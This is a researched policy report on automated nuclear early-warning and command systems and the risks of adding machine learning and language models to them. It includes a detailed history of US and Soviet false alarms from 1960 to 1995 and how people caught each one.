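# Speed, Opacity and Deception as Risks of Automated Nuclear Early-Warning and Response Systems

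## How a missile warning becomes a launch decision

A nuclear early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect missile launches and judge whether they are an attack. The United States and Russia have operated such systems since the Cold War, and China is now building one. The American system was first built to detect bombers. According to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), the United States and Canada set up fifty-seven radar stations around the Arctic Circle in the 1950s, while one of the first computer networks linked the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. By 1957 the Soviet Union had a ballistic missile that could reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes, and those radars could not detect it. The US Air Force finished a set of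 missile-warning radars in 1961 and began launching infrared satellites in the 1970s, and the system still relies on both.

Early warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces. The American system has more than 250 components, according to Cortino and Murphy. The Pentagon sorts their work into five functions: situation monitoring (which includes early warning), planning, decision-making, force direction (sending and cancelling orders) and force management (keeping weapons and crews ready). Under a standard that officials call "always/never", the system must always get a presidential launch order through and never let a weapon go off by accident or without the president's authority.

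Warning matters most to a state that keeps open the option of launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. Launching then could save missiles that the attack might destroy in their silos, but the government would have to judge from sensor data alone whether the attack was real. It would have proof if it waited for the first explosions, which the US system can detect with space-based sensors.

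Much of what the public knows about the American procedure comes from a 111-page instruction issued in September 2011 by US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a redacted copy that the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes cautions that newer rules may have replaced the instruction, but judges that its main design still holds.

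### From exhaust plume to track

A missile's engine gives off intense heat while it burns, and an infrared satellite detects the exhaust plume within minutes of liftoff. The main American constellation of these satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), sends its data to a control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where software and crews turn the data into event reports.

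Besides the heat of rockets, the sensors register aircraft afterburners and background noise, which STRATCOM says includes aurora, solar glare and interference. Software compares each signal with the characteristics of a launch and joins successive detections of what seems to be one moving object into a track. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how computers use the track to calculate the trajectory, the likely point of impact and the time left.

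STRATCOM divides the work into detection (picking out a launch from background noise), discrimination (deciding whether the launch threatens anyone the United States protects) and notification (passing the result to command centres). Each step can lead to a false alarm, which is a warning of an attack that is not taking place, or a missed attack, which is a real attack that the system fails to report. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because a sensor that reacts to fainter signals will miss fewer missiles but mistake sunlight for a launch more often. STRATCOM treats the balance as adjustable but concedes that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

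That balance depends on what people will do with the warning. Troops within range of a short-range missile need to take cover at once, so for regional or "theatre" warning STRATCOM accepts more false reports in exchange for speed. Under its theatre rules, a crew that issues a false report must send a cancellation, while a crew that fails to report a real missile has committed a "mission failure". For an attack on North America, STRATCOM demands warning that is "unambiguous" as well as timely. Hayes doubts that anyone can have such warning, because information in the real world is normally degraded. Procedures that assume otherwise are likely to mislead the people who follow them.

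Once the engine burns out, the plume disappears, and ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track the objects as they coast through space. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles should confirm an attack. Infrared sensors detect heat, while radars bounce radio waves off solid objects, so a natural effect that confuses one should not confuse the other. Two infrared satellites that detect the same plume from different angles can locate it more accurately, but they do not satisfy the rule.

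Accounts differ on where the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues place it early, with an alert going out only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe it as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. A rule about alerts would not oblige a president to wait for the radars before launching. The 2011 instruction also ties dual phenomenology to coverage, and STRATCOM rates a sensor system green with as little as 75 per cent of the threat area covered. The rule protects only to the extent that the two kinds of sensor fail independently.

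### Crews, conferences and the president

Satellites and radars send reports to the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system. The system is centred at the Cheyenne Mountain Complex in Colorado (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Staff at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian organisation, correlate the reports, and NORAD's commander assesses whether North America is under attack. If NORAD cannot make the assessment, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) does.

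A foreign launch counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, the area within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces, allies or "national security interests", a term that leaves a good deal to judgment. Scheduled American and Canadian launches do not count as threats.

Much of that judgment consists of asking people questions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes the Cold War routine. NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world to check the event. Meanwhile, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon opened a Missile Display Conference with the command posts of NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which at the time controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The command director told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America. When NORAD detected a possible attack on the United States, the Pentagon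 convened a Threat Assessment Conference.

Under 1977 procedures published by the National Security Archive, a NORAD assessment of "medium" or "high" immediately turned the Threat Assessment Conference into a Missile Attack Conference. According to the Archive, the most senior participant in that conference decided whether the situation required the president's involvement.

Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the Pentagon had opened a Threat Assessment Conference at 4.42 that afternoon and closed it seven minutes later, when NORAD found a computer mistake in one radar system. That radar came late in the warning sequence, so other sensors should have reported a real attack first. Odom considered an attack very unlikely from the beginning. The crews could draw on more than any single track contained, because they knew how the whole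 network should behave.

These procedures are half a century old, and the Pentagon has not published the thresholds that replaced them. The 2011 instruction does show that some human checks can be relaxed outside peacetime. In peacetime, an operator in the theatre warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile message, to prevent accidental releases. In a crisis or war, the site commander may drop the second action.

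Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The best-known aid to that decision is the Nuclear Decision Handbook, or "Black Book", a binder of reference material that Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Software in the command centres also sets out options and their consequences. Once the president has decided, other software helps to compose an authenticated order, the Emergency Action Message. STRATCOM's operations centre in Nebraska can send it to missile silos, bombers and submarines by landline or radio, and aircraft can relay it if an attack has destroyed ground stations. For a missile fired from another continent, the whole process from the first infrared detection to this message must take less than half an hour.

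### Russia and China

Russia's system resembles the American one in outline. Saltini and colleagues describe both as vast Cold War systems that link hundreds of nodes on the ground, in the air and in space under a single decision-maker. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a semi-automated system that could enable a launch without further action by the leadership. It is much harder to establish how Russian crews grade a warning and what they must confirm before it reaches the president. Hayes published the American procedures partly in the hope that other nuclear states would begin to reveal theirs, and notes that the United States and its adversaries lack even a shared vocabulary for the subject.

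The most detailed figures on China come from an adversary, the US Department of Defense. Its *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) assesses that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, similar to launch on warning. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably corroborate the alert. In December 2024 the Chinese military launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as such a counterstrike would require, and it has likely loaded more than 100 silos with missiles for this role.

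A country can have two kinds of sensor without having a dual-phenomenology rule, which requires that they agree. Richter and Tom, two student researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that China probably has no firm rule of this kind. Their main evidence is a body of Chinese technical papers on sensor fusion, the combining of data from several sensors into one assessment. Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working if one of them fails. But a fused assessment can hide what each sensor contributed, which dual phenomenology depends on knowing. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI. The writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts.

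There is evidence on the other side. A Chinese expert writing in the *PLA Daily* in 2021 used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated retaliation, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom themselves say that outsiders cannot judge Chinese practice with high confidence. Engineers' journal articles are better evidence of what interests Chinese researchers than of what Chinese leaders would demand before firing.

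### Rules, classifiers and language models

Arguments about "AI in nuclear command" often run together three kinds of software that work, and fail, in different ways.

Fixed-rule automation has been in service for decades. An engineer writes a condition and the program applies it, for example by raising an alert if the heat signature or trajectory exceeds a preset threshold. The STRATCOM instruction includes more routine examples, such as a program that deletes the second copy when a message arrives over both a fast link and a slow one. Anyone with access to the code can work out what such a rule will do with a given input. The automation can still fail because of a bug, a broken component or an unforeseen event.

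A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as missile or not missile. With machine learning, developers supply many past tracks, each labelled real or false, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to match the labels as well as it can, so no engineer writes the dividing rule. The trained classifier may combine dozens of features and separate cases that a simple threshold would confuse. But it usually produces a score, and someone still has to choose the score at which a track counts as a missile, so the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks remains. The training data can include test launches and missiles fired in conventional wars, but no nuclear missile attack, because none has occurred.

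Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text and produce text, so they are more likely to be used in decision-support systems than in detecting a plume. These systems summarise, predict or recommend while a person decides. A staff officer might use a language model to condense intelligence reports or draft courses of action. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that these models may pose a more immediate risk than people suppose, because they can affect a nuclear decision from outside NC3. For example, an analyst with no nuclear duties might use a model to prepare an assessment that feeds into a broader one, which then reaches the president with no mention of the model. Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, considered the models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for this work and wanted officials to disclose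 any use of them. Better models would weaken the first objection, but a president would still need to know where an assessment came from.

### What software does in 2026, and what is planned

Software already handles most of the steps between American missile-warning sensors and operators' screens. Long describes the processing of infrared and radar data as highly automated. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the system semi-automated, with computers detecting and tracking possible launches and operators interpreting what they are. Saltini and colleagues add that software reports the readiness of nuclear forces without anyone having to ask each unit, and stress that none of these programs decides to launch. In September 2025, Space Operations Command, a part of the US Space Force, accepted new data-processing software for its missile-warning satellites. Its announcement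 described the software as faster, more accurate and "more automated" but did not mention AI.

Experts disagree about whether machine learning has already entered NC3. At a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026, participants assumed that AI was already part of some components. Five months earlier, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into NC3. Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration had begun, but they were inferring this from official statements.

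Some of this disagreement is about what counts as part of NC3. Long points out that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning to process satellite images, and that planners rely on those images for targeting, including nuclear targeting. Anyone who counts such work as part of NC3 will side with the roundtable. There is much less evidence of AI in the warning chain itself or in the systems that would help the president decide. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that the integration of AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They added that progress had not stopped, and gave the cybersecurity of NC3 as an example.

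The best-documented attempt to put a learned classifier into missile warning is a program by the defence company Northrop Grumman to reduce false missile tracks. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false events for every real one. These false events are sensor tracks that crews check and discard, far short of an alarm that the country is under attack. The program uses features such as motion, speed and altitude to score tracks, and removes those it scores as false before they reach an operator. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false ones and no real ones. At the quoted ratio, crews would still see about 240 false tracks for each real one.

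The report that the filter discarded no real tracks needs more scrutiny than the 80 per cent figure, because discarding a real track could contribute to a missed attack. Sodders does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the sample had the same mix as daily operations, only about 83 were, and a filter that wrongly discarded 2 per cent of real tracks would have a nearly one-in-five chance of losing none of them. The developers may well have included more real tracks than that, but the published result does not show how often the filter would lose one.

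The ratio implies about five real events a month, but Hayes cites six to twenty missiles in a single uneventful shift at Buckley. The two figures presumably count different things.

C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, reported that Northrop Grumman was aiming to deliver the software in early 2025. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the Space Force would begin using it at SBIRS ground stations that year. There is no public confirmation that it did, and in November 2026 Agahi was still describing what the software could do "if successful".

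In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, published a more ambitious plan, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. Companies have until 24 September to respond. The office wants AI software that fuses live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor data, and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. The software must display data within 5 seconds of their arrival, with a goal of 2 seconds. It must attach confidence scores to alerts and produce both displays for people and machine-to-machine outputs that can drive automated command-and-control processes.

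The call does not specify how much people will do. The alerts must support "analyst-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and automated modes. A human in the loop must approve before the system can act. A human on the loop usually means someone who supervises a system that acts unless stopped. In the automated mode, the system acts without human approval or supervision.

Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, places the call in missile defence, where operators short of interceptors must decide in moments which incoming missile to shoot at. A delay of seconds can lead to deaths, and a mistaken shot wastes an interceptor. The call does not mention nuclear command, but Hayes shows that the same satellites and ground stations serve both theatre and strategic warning, so a tool that the Pentagon buys for one could easily be used for the other. The Defense Innovation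 Unit does require "data provenance", a record of where each piece of information came from, which would help a crew see whether infrared and radar had each confirmed a launch or whether a high score rested mostly on one of them. It is unknown whether any product can deliver this within 2 seconds, since the call describes what the Pentagon wants and no supplier has yet shown that it can be built.

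In 2025 STRATCOM's commander, General Anthony Cotton, called AI "central" to modernising NC3 and told the Senate that the command would use it "to enable and accelerate decision-making", with human judgment as the final authority. These plans are vague on detail. New infrared satellites are due to replace SBIRS. As of May 2026, according to Cortino and Murphy, the Space Force planned to launch the first that year and two more for polar coverage from 2028.

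Much of the information an outsider would need to judge these plans is secret. In the 2011 instruction, censors redacted the measures STRATCOM uses to score its warning performance and the method crews would use to issue strategic warnings if both main processing sites failed. There are no current public figures for how many events the system detects and dismisses each day. Saltini and colleagues report that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have each worked with the US nuclear weapons establishment on testing language models, but the details are classified. The public evidence supports neither a firm claim that AI is absent from nuclear warning nor a firm claim that it is already used extensively there.

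Critics of further automation most often name three risks. The risk of speed is that faster processing will give crews, commanders and presidents less time to question a warning, rather than more. The risk of opacity is that a model will produce a threat assessment whose basis nobody in the chain of command can explain or check before the decision is due. The risk of deception is that an adversary will feed the system false signals or corrupted data, causing it to report an attack that is not happening or miss a real one.

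## False alarms from 1960 to 1995 and what stopped them

The fullest public count of American false alarms covers only eighteen months. After two alarms in June 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) counts how often the command posts joined a Missile Display Conference, the lowest of three levels of emergency call. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine conferences and 78 about detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Routine conferences rose from about four a day to twelve, while those about possible threats took place roughly every four days over the eighteen months.

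All 3,703 routine conferences followed either something a sensor had detected or a change in how the sensors were set up. Faulty computers and communications equipment were a separate source of false reports and caused the most serious alarms of the period. NORAD estimated that they produced two or three false reports a year, but nobody had kept records of these before June 1980.

Very few events led to a Threat Assessment Conference, which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hart and Goldwater list four, on 3 October and 9 November 1979 and on 15 March and 3 June 1980. No Missile Attack Conference, the highest level, had ever taken place. The period was not unusually bad, since the radar error of June 1978 had already led to the third Threat Assessment Conference of that year.

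The conference of 3 October 1979 began at four in the morning. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described listening to NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the four or five minutes left. Strictly, the Pentagon's duty officer should have opened a more serious call with Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed.

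Two days later the cause was still unknown. One possible cause was a Soviet object falling out of orbit, but Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, thought this was becoming less likely, partly because the radar's software should have recognised such an object. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the false alarm to a falling rocket body, without explaining why the software had not recognised it.

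On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of an exercise. From an early track, a computer can calculate only a "fan" of places where a missile might land. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when the crews knew the actual impact points. Dual phenomenology would not have helped, because a second kind of sensor would have confirmed the launches.

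### Moonrise at Thule, 5 October 1960

The first well-known false alarm came from a new missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, when its beam reflected off the moon rising over Norway. A radio pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, compared with a few hundredths of a second for a missile 3,000 miles away. According to the usual explanation, the radar had sent out many more pulses before the echoes returned, and its computer matched the echoes to these more recent pulses, which made the moon appear much closer than it was.

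The radar reported dozens of incoming missiles, and NORAD went to its maximum alert level, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. No good public figure exists for how long the alert lasted, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a declassified history of the warning system, says officers quickly understood that the report was false. In the version veterans have often told, NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian air marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack on the United States seem unlikely.

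### Test data at NORAD, 9 November 1979

Nineteen years later, NORAD's warning displays showed a simulated Soviet attack that its own staff had written. According to the National Security Archive, engineers had been testing software on NORAD's main computer system, known as 427M, when the simulation moved to the live display for reasons nobody could explain. The Archive calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape a distortion. In a letter the Archive has published, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, said that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier recommended a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one.

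The best account of the next few minutes is a memorandum from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. The displays showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and the National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400 ballistic missiles. A test scenario is meant to look like a real attack, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that this attack was false.

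The warning went out automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference. Ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, also took off, without the president.

Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces also responded. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says both forces were on "full alert". Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear force had raised its alert. Brown had an interest in defending the system, but his report is better evidence than summaries written decades later. It was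 a top-secret report to the president, written less than two weeks after the event, and in it he freely admitted other mistakes, including the launch of the fighters and the command post.

Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within sixty seconds that something was wrong, and the conference judged the threat false in less than six minutes. According to one National Security Archive headline, however, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". That is hard to reconcile with Brown's memorandum or with the absence of a subsequent Missile Attack Conference. The word "no" may be missing from the headline.

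Officers could tell the alarm was false because the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Some of the sensor data reached the command posts without passing through NORAD's computers. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, within minutes officers had reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites.

Brown assured Carter that test data could not enter the system as real data again, because nobody would be allowed to connect a test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, it happened twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, the computer at a radar site still undergoing trials treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and put a switch in the wrong position.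 Neither error caused any military reaction. A general was monitoring each test, and all the participants in the second had received 72 hours' notice. Advance warning had not kept test data out of the live system, but it let people recognise the data when they appeared. NORAD eventually got its separate test centre, which cost $16 million.

Moscow also learned of the alarm, from newspapers. On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter in a private message that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by reports that nobody had told the president. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign, and the United States eventually replied that it was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, thought the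 Soviets could hardly be blamed for worrying. He wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them was disturbing.

### A failed chip, 3 and 6 June 1980

NORAD sent a continuous test message to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip failed in the small computer that prepared these messages, and random 2s began replacing the zeros, so a line that should have read 000 could read 002 or 200.

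The fault first appeared on 28 May, for six seconds, and no one acted on it. At about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command headquarters in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes what followed. The count at Strategic Air Command jumped to 200. In less than two minutes bomber crews were on their way to their aircraft to start the engines. After six minutes the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and after twelve the Pentagon's display showed an attack as well. The Pentagon's display later showed 220 missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

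By then the command posts were convinced that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer convened a Threat Assessment Conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference set off further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and the bomber crews stood down a minute later.

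Officers disbelieved the displays for three reasons. No satellite or radar had reported a launch, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and the command posts' displays showed different attacks. When Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, the staff there saw nothing, because their own screens received data by another route. This was reassuring, but it also pointed to a serious design flaw, since NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

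Engineers then added a program to catch the error if it recurred. NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration for three days to find the fault, and on the afternoon of 6 June the false missile warnings returned. The new program did not stop them. Bomber crews started their engines again, and this time the alert lasted 17 minutes. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, lists this as a fifth Threat Assessment Conference. The senators do not, and a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), supports them by noting that officers had kept the alarm below that level.

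NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It later changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command had instructed its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. It now required the officer, under most conditions, to first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. Even so, Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

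A well-known Cold War story is probably about the June 1980 alarm. Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, repeated in a memoir Brzezinski's account of a 3 a.m. call from Odom, who reported about 250 Soviet missiles and then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which would date the call to November 1979, and UPI (2019) also puts the November alarm at 3 a.m. Kimball dates the call to June 1980, and the records favour this date. The June alarm began at 2.26 a.m., the displayed numbers jumped from about 200 to about 2,000, and Odom wrote of having monitored the June conference "last night".

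Gates published his second-hand account in 1996. If it is accurate, the White House was still receiving news of the attack after staff at the command posts had stopped believing in it. Brown told Carter that the people who needed to know had recognised the false indication within two or three minutes, but Brzezinski was apparently still waiting for confirmation well after that.

### Sunlight on clouds, 26 September 1983

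The Senate report has no Soviet counterpart. Most of what outsiders know about the 1983 alarm comes from Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, and from other retired officers, who began to speak about it publicly in the 1990s.

The Soviet Union's Oko satellites observed American missile fields at a shallow angle to make a rocket's plume stand out against space and to keep reflected sunlight out of the sensor's view. Soon after midnight on 26 September, close to the autumn equinox, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that sunlight reflecting off high clouds still reached the infrared sensor, and the computer classified it as a launch.

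The computer reported one missile and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, responsible for assessing the satellite data and reporting to higher command. By some accounts the computer had already sent the warning there automatically. Petrov telephoned to say that it was a false alarm before radar could confirm it. About a quarter of an hour later, when real warheads would have come over the horizon, Soviet radars detected none.

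Petrov gave several reasons for that report. An American first strike would surely involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new, and as an engineer who knew it well, he did not fully trust it. Specialists watching the satellite's visual images could not see a missile. The political situation, however, made an attack more plausible. Relations with Washington were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Petrov later admitted that he had not been certain. He received a reprimand for not keeping the duty log up to date.

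### A Norwegian research rocket, 25 January 1995

A real rocket caused the 1995 alarm in Russia. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a four-stage Black Brant XII from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than the research rockets that usually flew from there, and it climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews.

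A radar near Murmansk detected a fast-climbing object that resembled a missile from an American submarine. A single missile would make little sense as an attack on its own, but military planners had long feared that one warhead exploding at high altitude could blind radars ahead of a larger strike. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used the "black suitcase", the portable terminal that connects a Russian president to the nuclear command system, for the first time.

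Within several minutes the track showed that the rocket was heading north, away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Russia's satellites had detected no launches from the American missile fields.

### Where the faults lay

| Alarm | Cause | How far it went | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | Sensor physics | NORAD's highest alert | Brief; no exact figure | Identifying the moon; Khrushchev's visit to New York |
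| 3 October 1979 | Uncertain; possibly sensor physics | Threat Assessment Conference | A few minutes | No second radar; impact time passed |
| 9 November 1979 | Software and procedure | Threat Assessment Conference; fighters and command post airborne | Under 6 minutes | Raw data from satellites and radars |
| 15 March 1980 | Real missiles, ambiguous track | Threat Assessment Conference | 5 minutes | Further tracking |
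| 3 June 1980 | Hardware, with poor message design | Threat Assessment Conference; bomber engines running | 32 minutes | Silent sensors; displays that disagreed |
| 6 June 1980 | The same | Missile Display Conference; bomber engines running | 17 minutes | The same |
| 26 September 1983 | Sensor physics | Soviet higher command | About a quarter of an hour | Petrov's judgment, then radar |
| 25 January 1995 | Failed communication | President Yeltsin | Several minutes | The rocket's course |

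The check that worked in each case depended on where the error had entered. In November 1979 and June 1980 it entered after the sensors had collected their data, so anyone who checked that data could see that there was no attack. Raw data helped much less with the moon's echoes and the sunlight reflected off clouds, because the sensors had detected real signals. An officer at Thule or in Petrov's bunker needed either a different kind of sensor or a reason to doubt the whole picture. In March 1980 and January 1995 the rockets were real. More sensors would have made the crews more certain that rockets were in the air, and only the trajectory, or the message that Norway had sent, could show that they were harmless.

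Waiting would have exposed every one of these errors, because no missiles would have arrived. But Odom had only four or five minutes in October 1979. A state that plans to launch on warning chooses to limit how long it can wait.

Political context helped expose some false alarms but could have made others more dangerous. Khrushchev's presence in New York made an attack implausible in 1960. In 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, tension between the superpowers was low enough for officers to be sceptical from the start. That scepticism would have been harder to justify in autumn 1983, when Petrov reasoned from the size of the apparent attack.

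### How close the calls were

People who worked in or investigated the American system mostly concluded that it had worked. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war in June 1980. People had caught the machines' error. Starting the bombers' engines was meant to save the aircraft if the attack was real, and many more steps remained before an order to attack. Brown drew the same lesson from the November 1979 false alarm, telling Carter that the system corrected errors before they could compound dangerously. In Warrior Maven, the defence analyst Peter Huessy relies on the Senate report to call talk of a near miss "greatly exaggerated", and points out that the Missile Attack Conference had never met.

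GAO's auditors were more worried than the senators. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and it testified in 1985 that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". But a false warning could cause an international crisis without coming close to causing a nuclear war, and GAO's 1981 report gives no evidence that anyone came nearer to ordering a launch than the senators had said. GAO was mainly investigating how NORAD bought and managed its computers, and it checked its facts against the Senate's and the Air Force's.

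Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that the same faults could have had worse results in other circumstances, according to the National Security Archive's summary. Had Soviet missile tests coincided with the false data, the sensors would have detected real launches at the same time. In a political crisis, commanders might have launched bombers rather than only starting their engines. Both coincidences were plausible, since the Soviet launches from the Kurils came less than three months before the chip failed, and false warnings had also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Sagan also thinks that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and so avoided the larger lesson, that the fault lay in how they had designed and run the system.

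The repairs support Sagan on this last point. Brown's ban on unannounced tests did not keep test data out of the live system, and the program that engineers wrote after 3 June failed three days later. People in different places stopped each alarm by comparing independent data. That supports the officials' claim that there were several layers of protection, but gives much less support to their confidence that they knew how to prevent the next fault. After the June alarms, Brown told Carter privately that they had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". Yet days later, in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), he recommended telling the public that there was "no chance" of an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer data.

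Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of American nuclear policy, believed the safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war planners made launching under attack a standing option. Before that, a president would have had stronger confirmation that an attack was under way or had already happened. If Blair is right, the checks of 1979 and 1980 worked even though the system was beginning to allow less time for them.

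Petrov had no authority to launch anything in 1983, and the evidence does not fully support the popular story that he alone saved the world. When the United Nations hosted a ceremony in his honour in 2006, Russia's mission in New York objected that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision would have needed confirmation from several systems, including radar. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the technical point is sound, because radars would have contradicted the satellites before any warhead could have arrived. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has also argued that a satellite warning alone was unlikely to lead to a launch.

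Petrov stopped a false warning early, and at least one more check remained after his. His decision still mattered, because a confident report of an attack would have reached leaders who feared an American first strike and had few minutes to think. Nobody can say how they would have reacted, and it is equally speculative to claim that they were certain to hold back or certain to launch.

The 1995 alarm went higher up the chain of command but looks less dangerous. Relations between Russia and the United States were good, there was only one rocket, and Russia's satellites showed no other launches. Yeltsin talked publicly about his nuclear suitcase the next day, which suggests that he wanted credit for vigilance more than that he had nearly fired. Activating the suitcase was still a serious failure, because Norway had sent Russia information that would have prevented the alarm, and someone in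 Russia had not passed it on.

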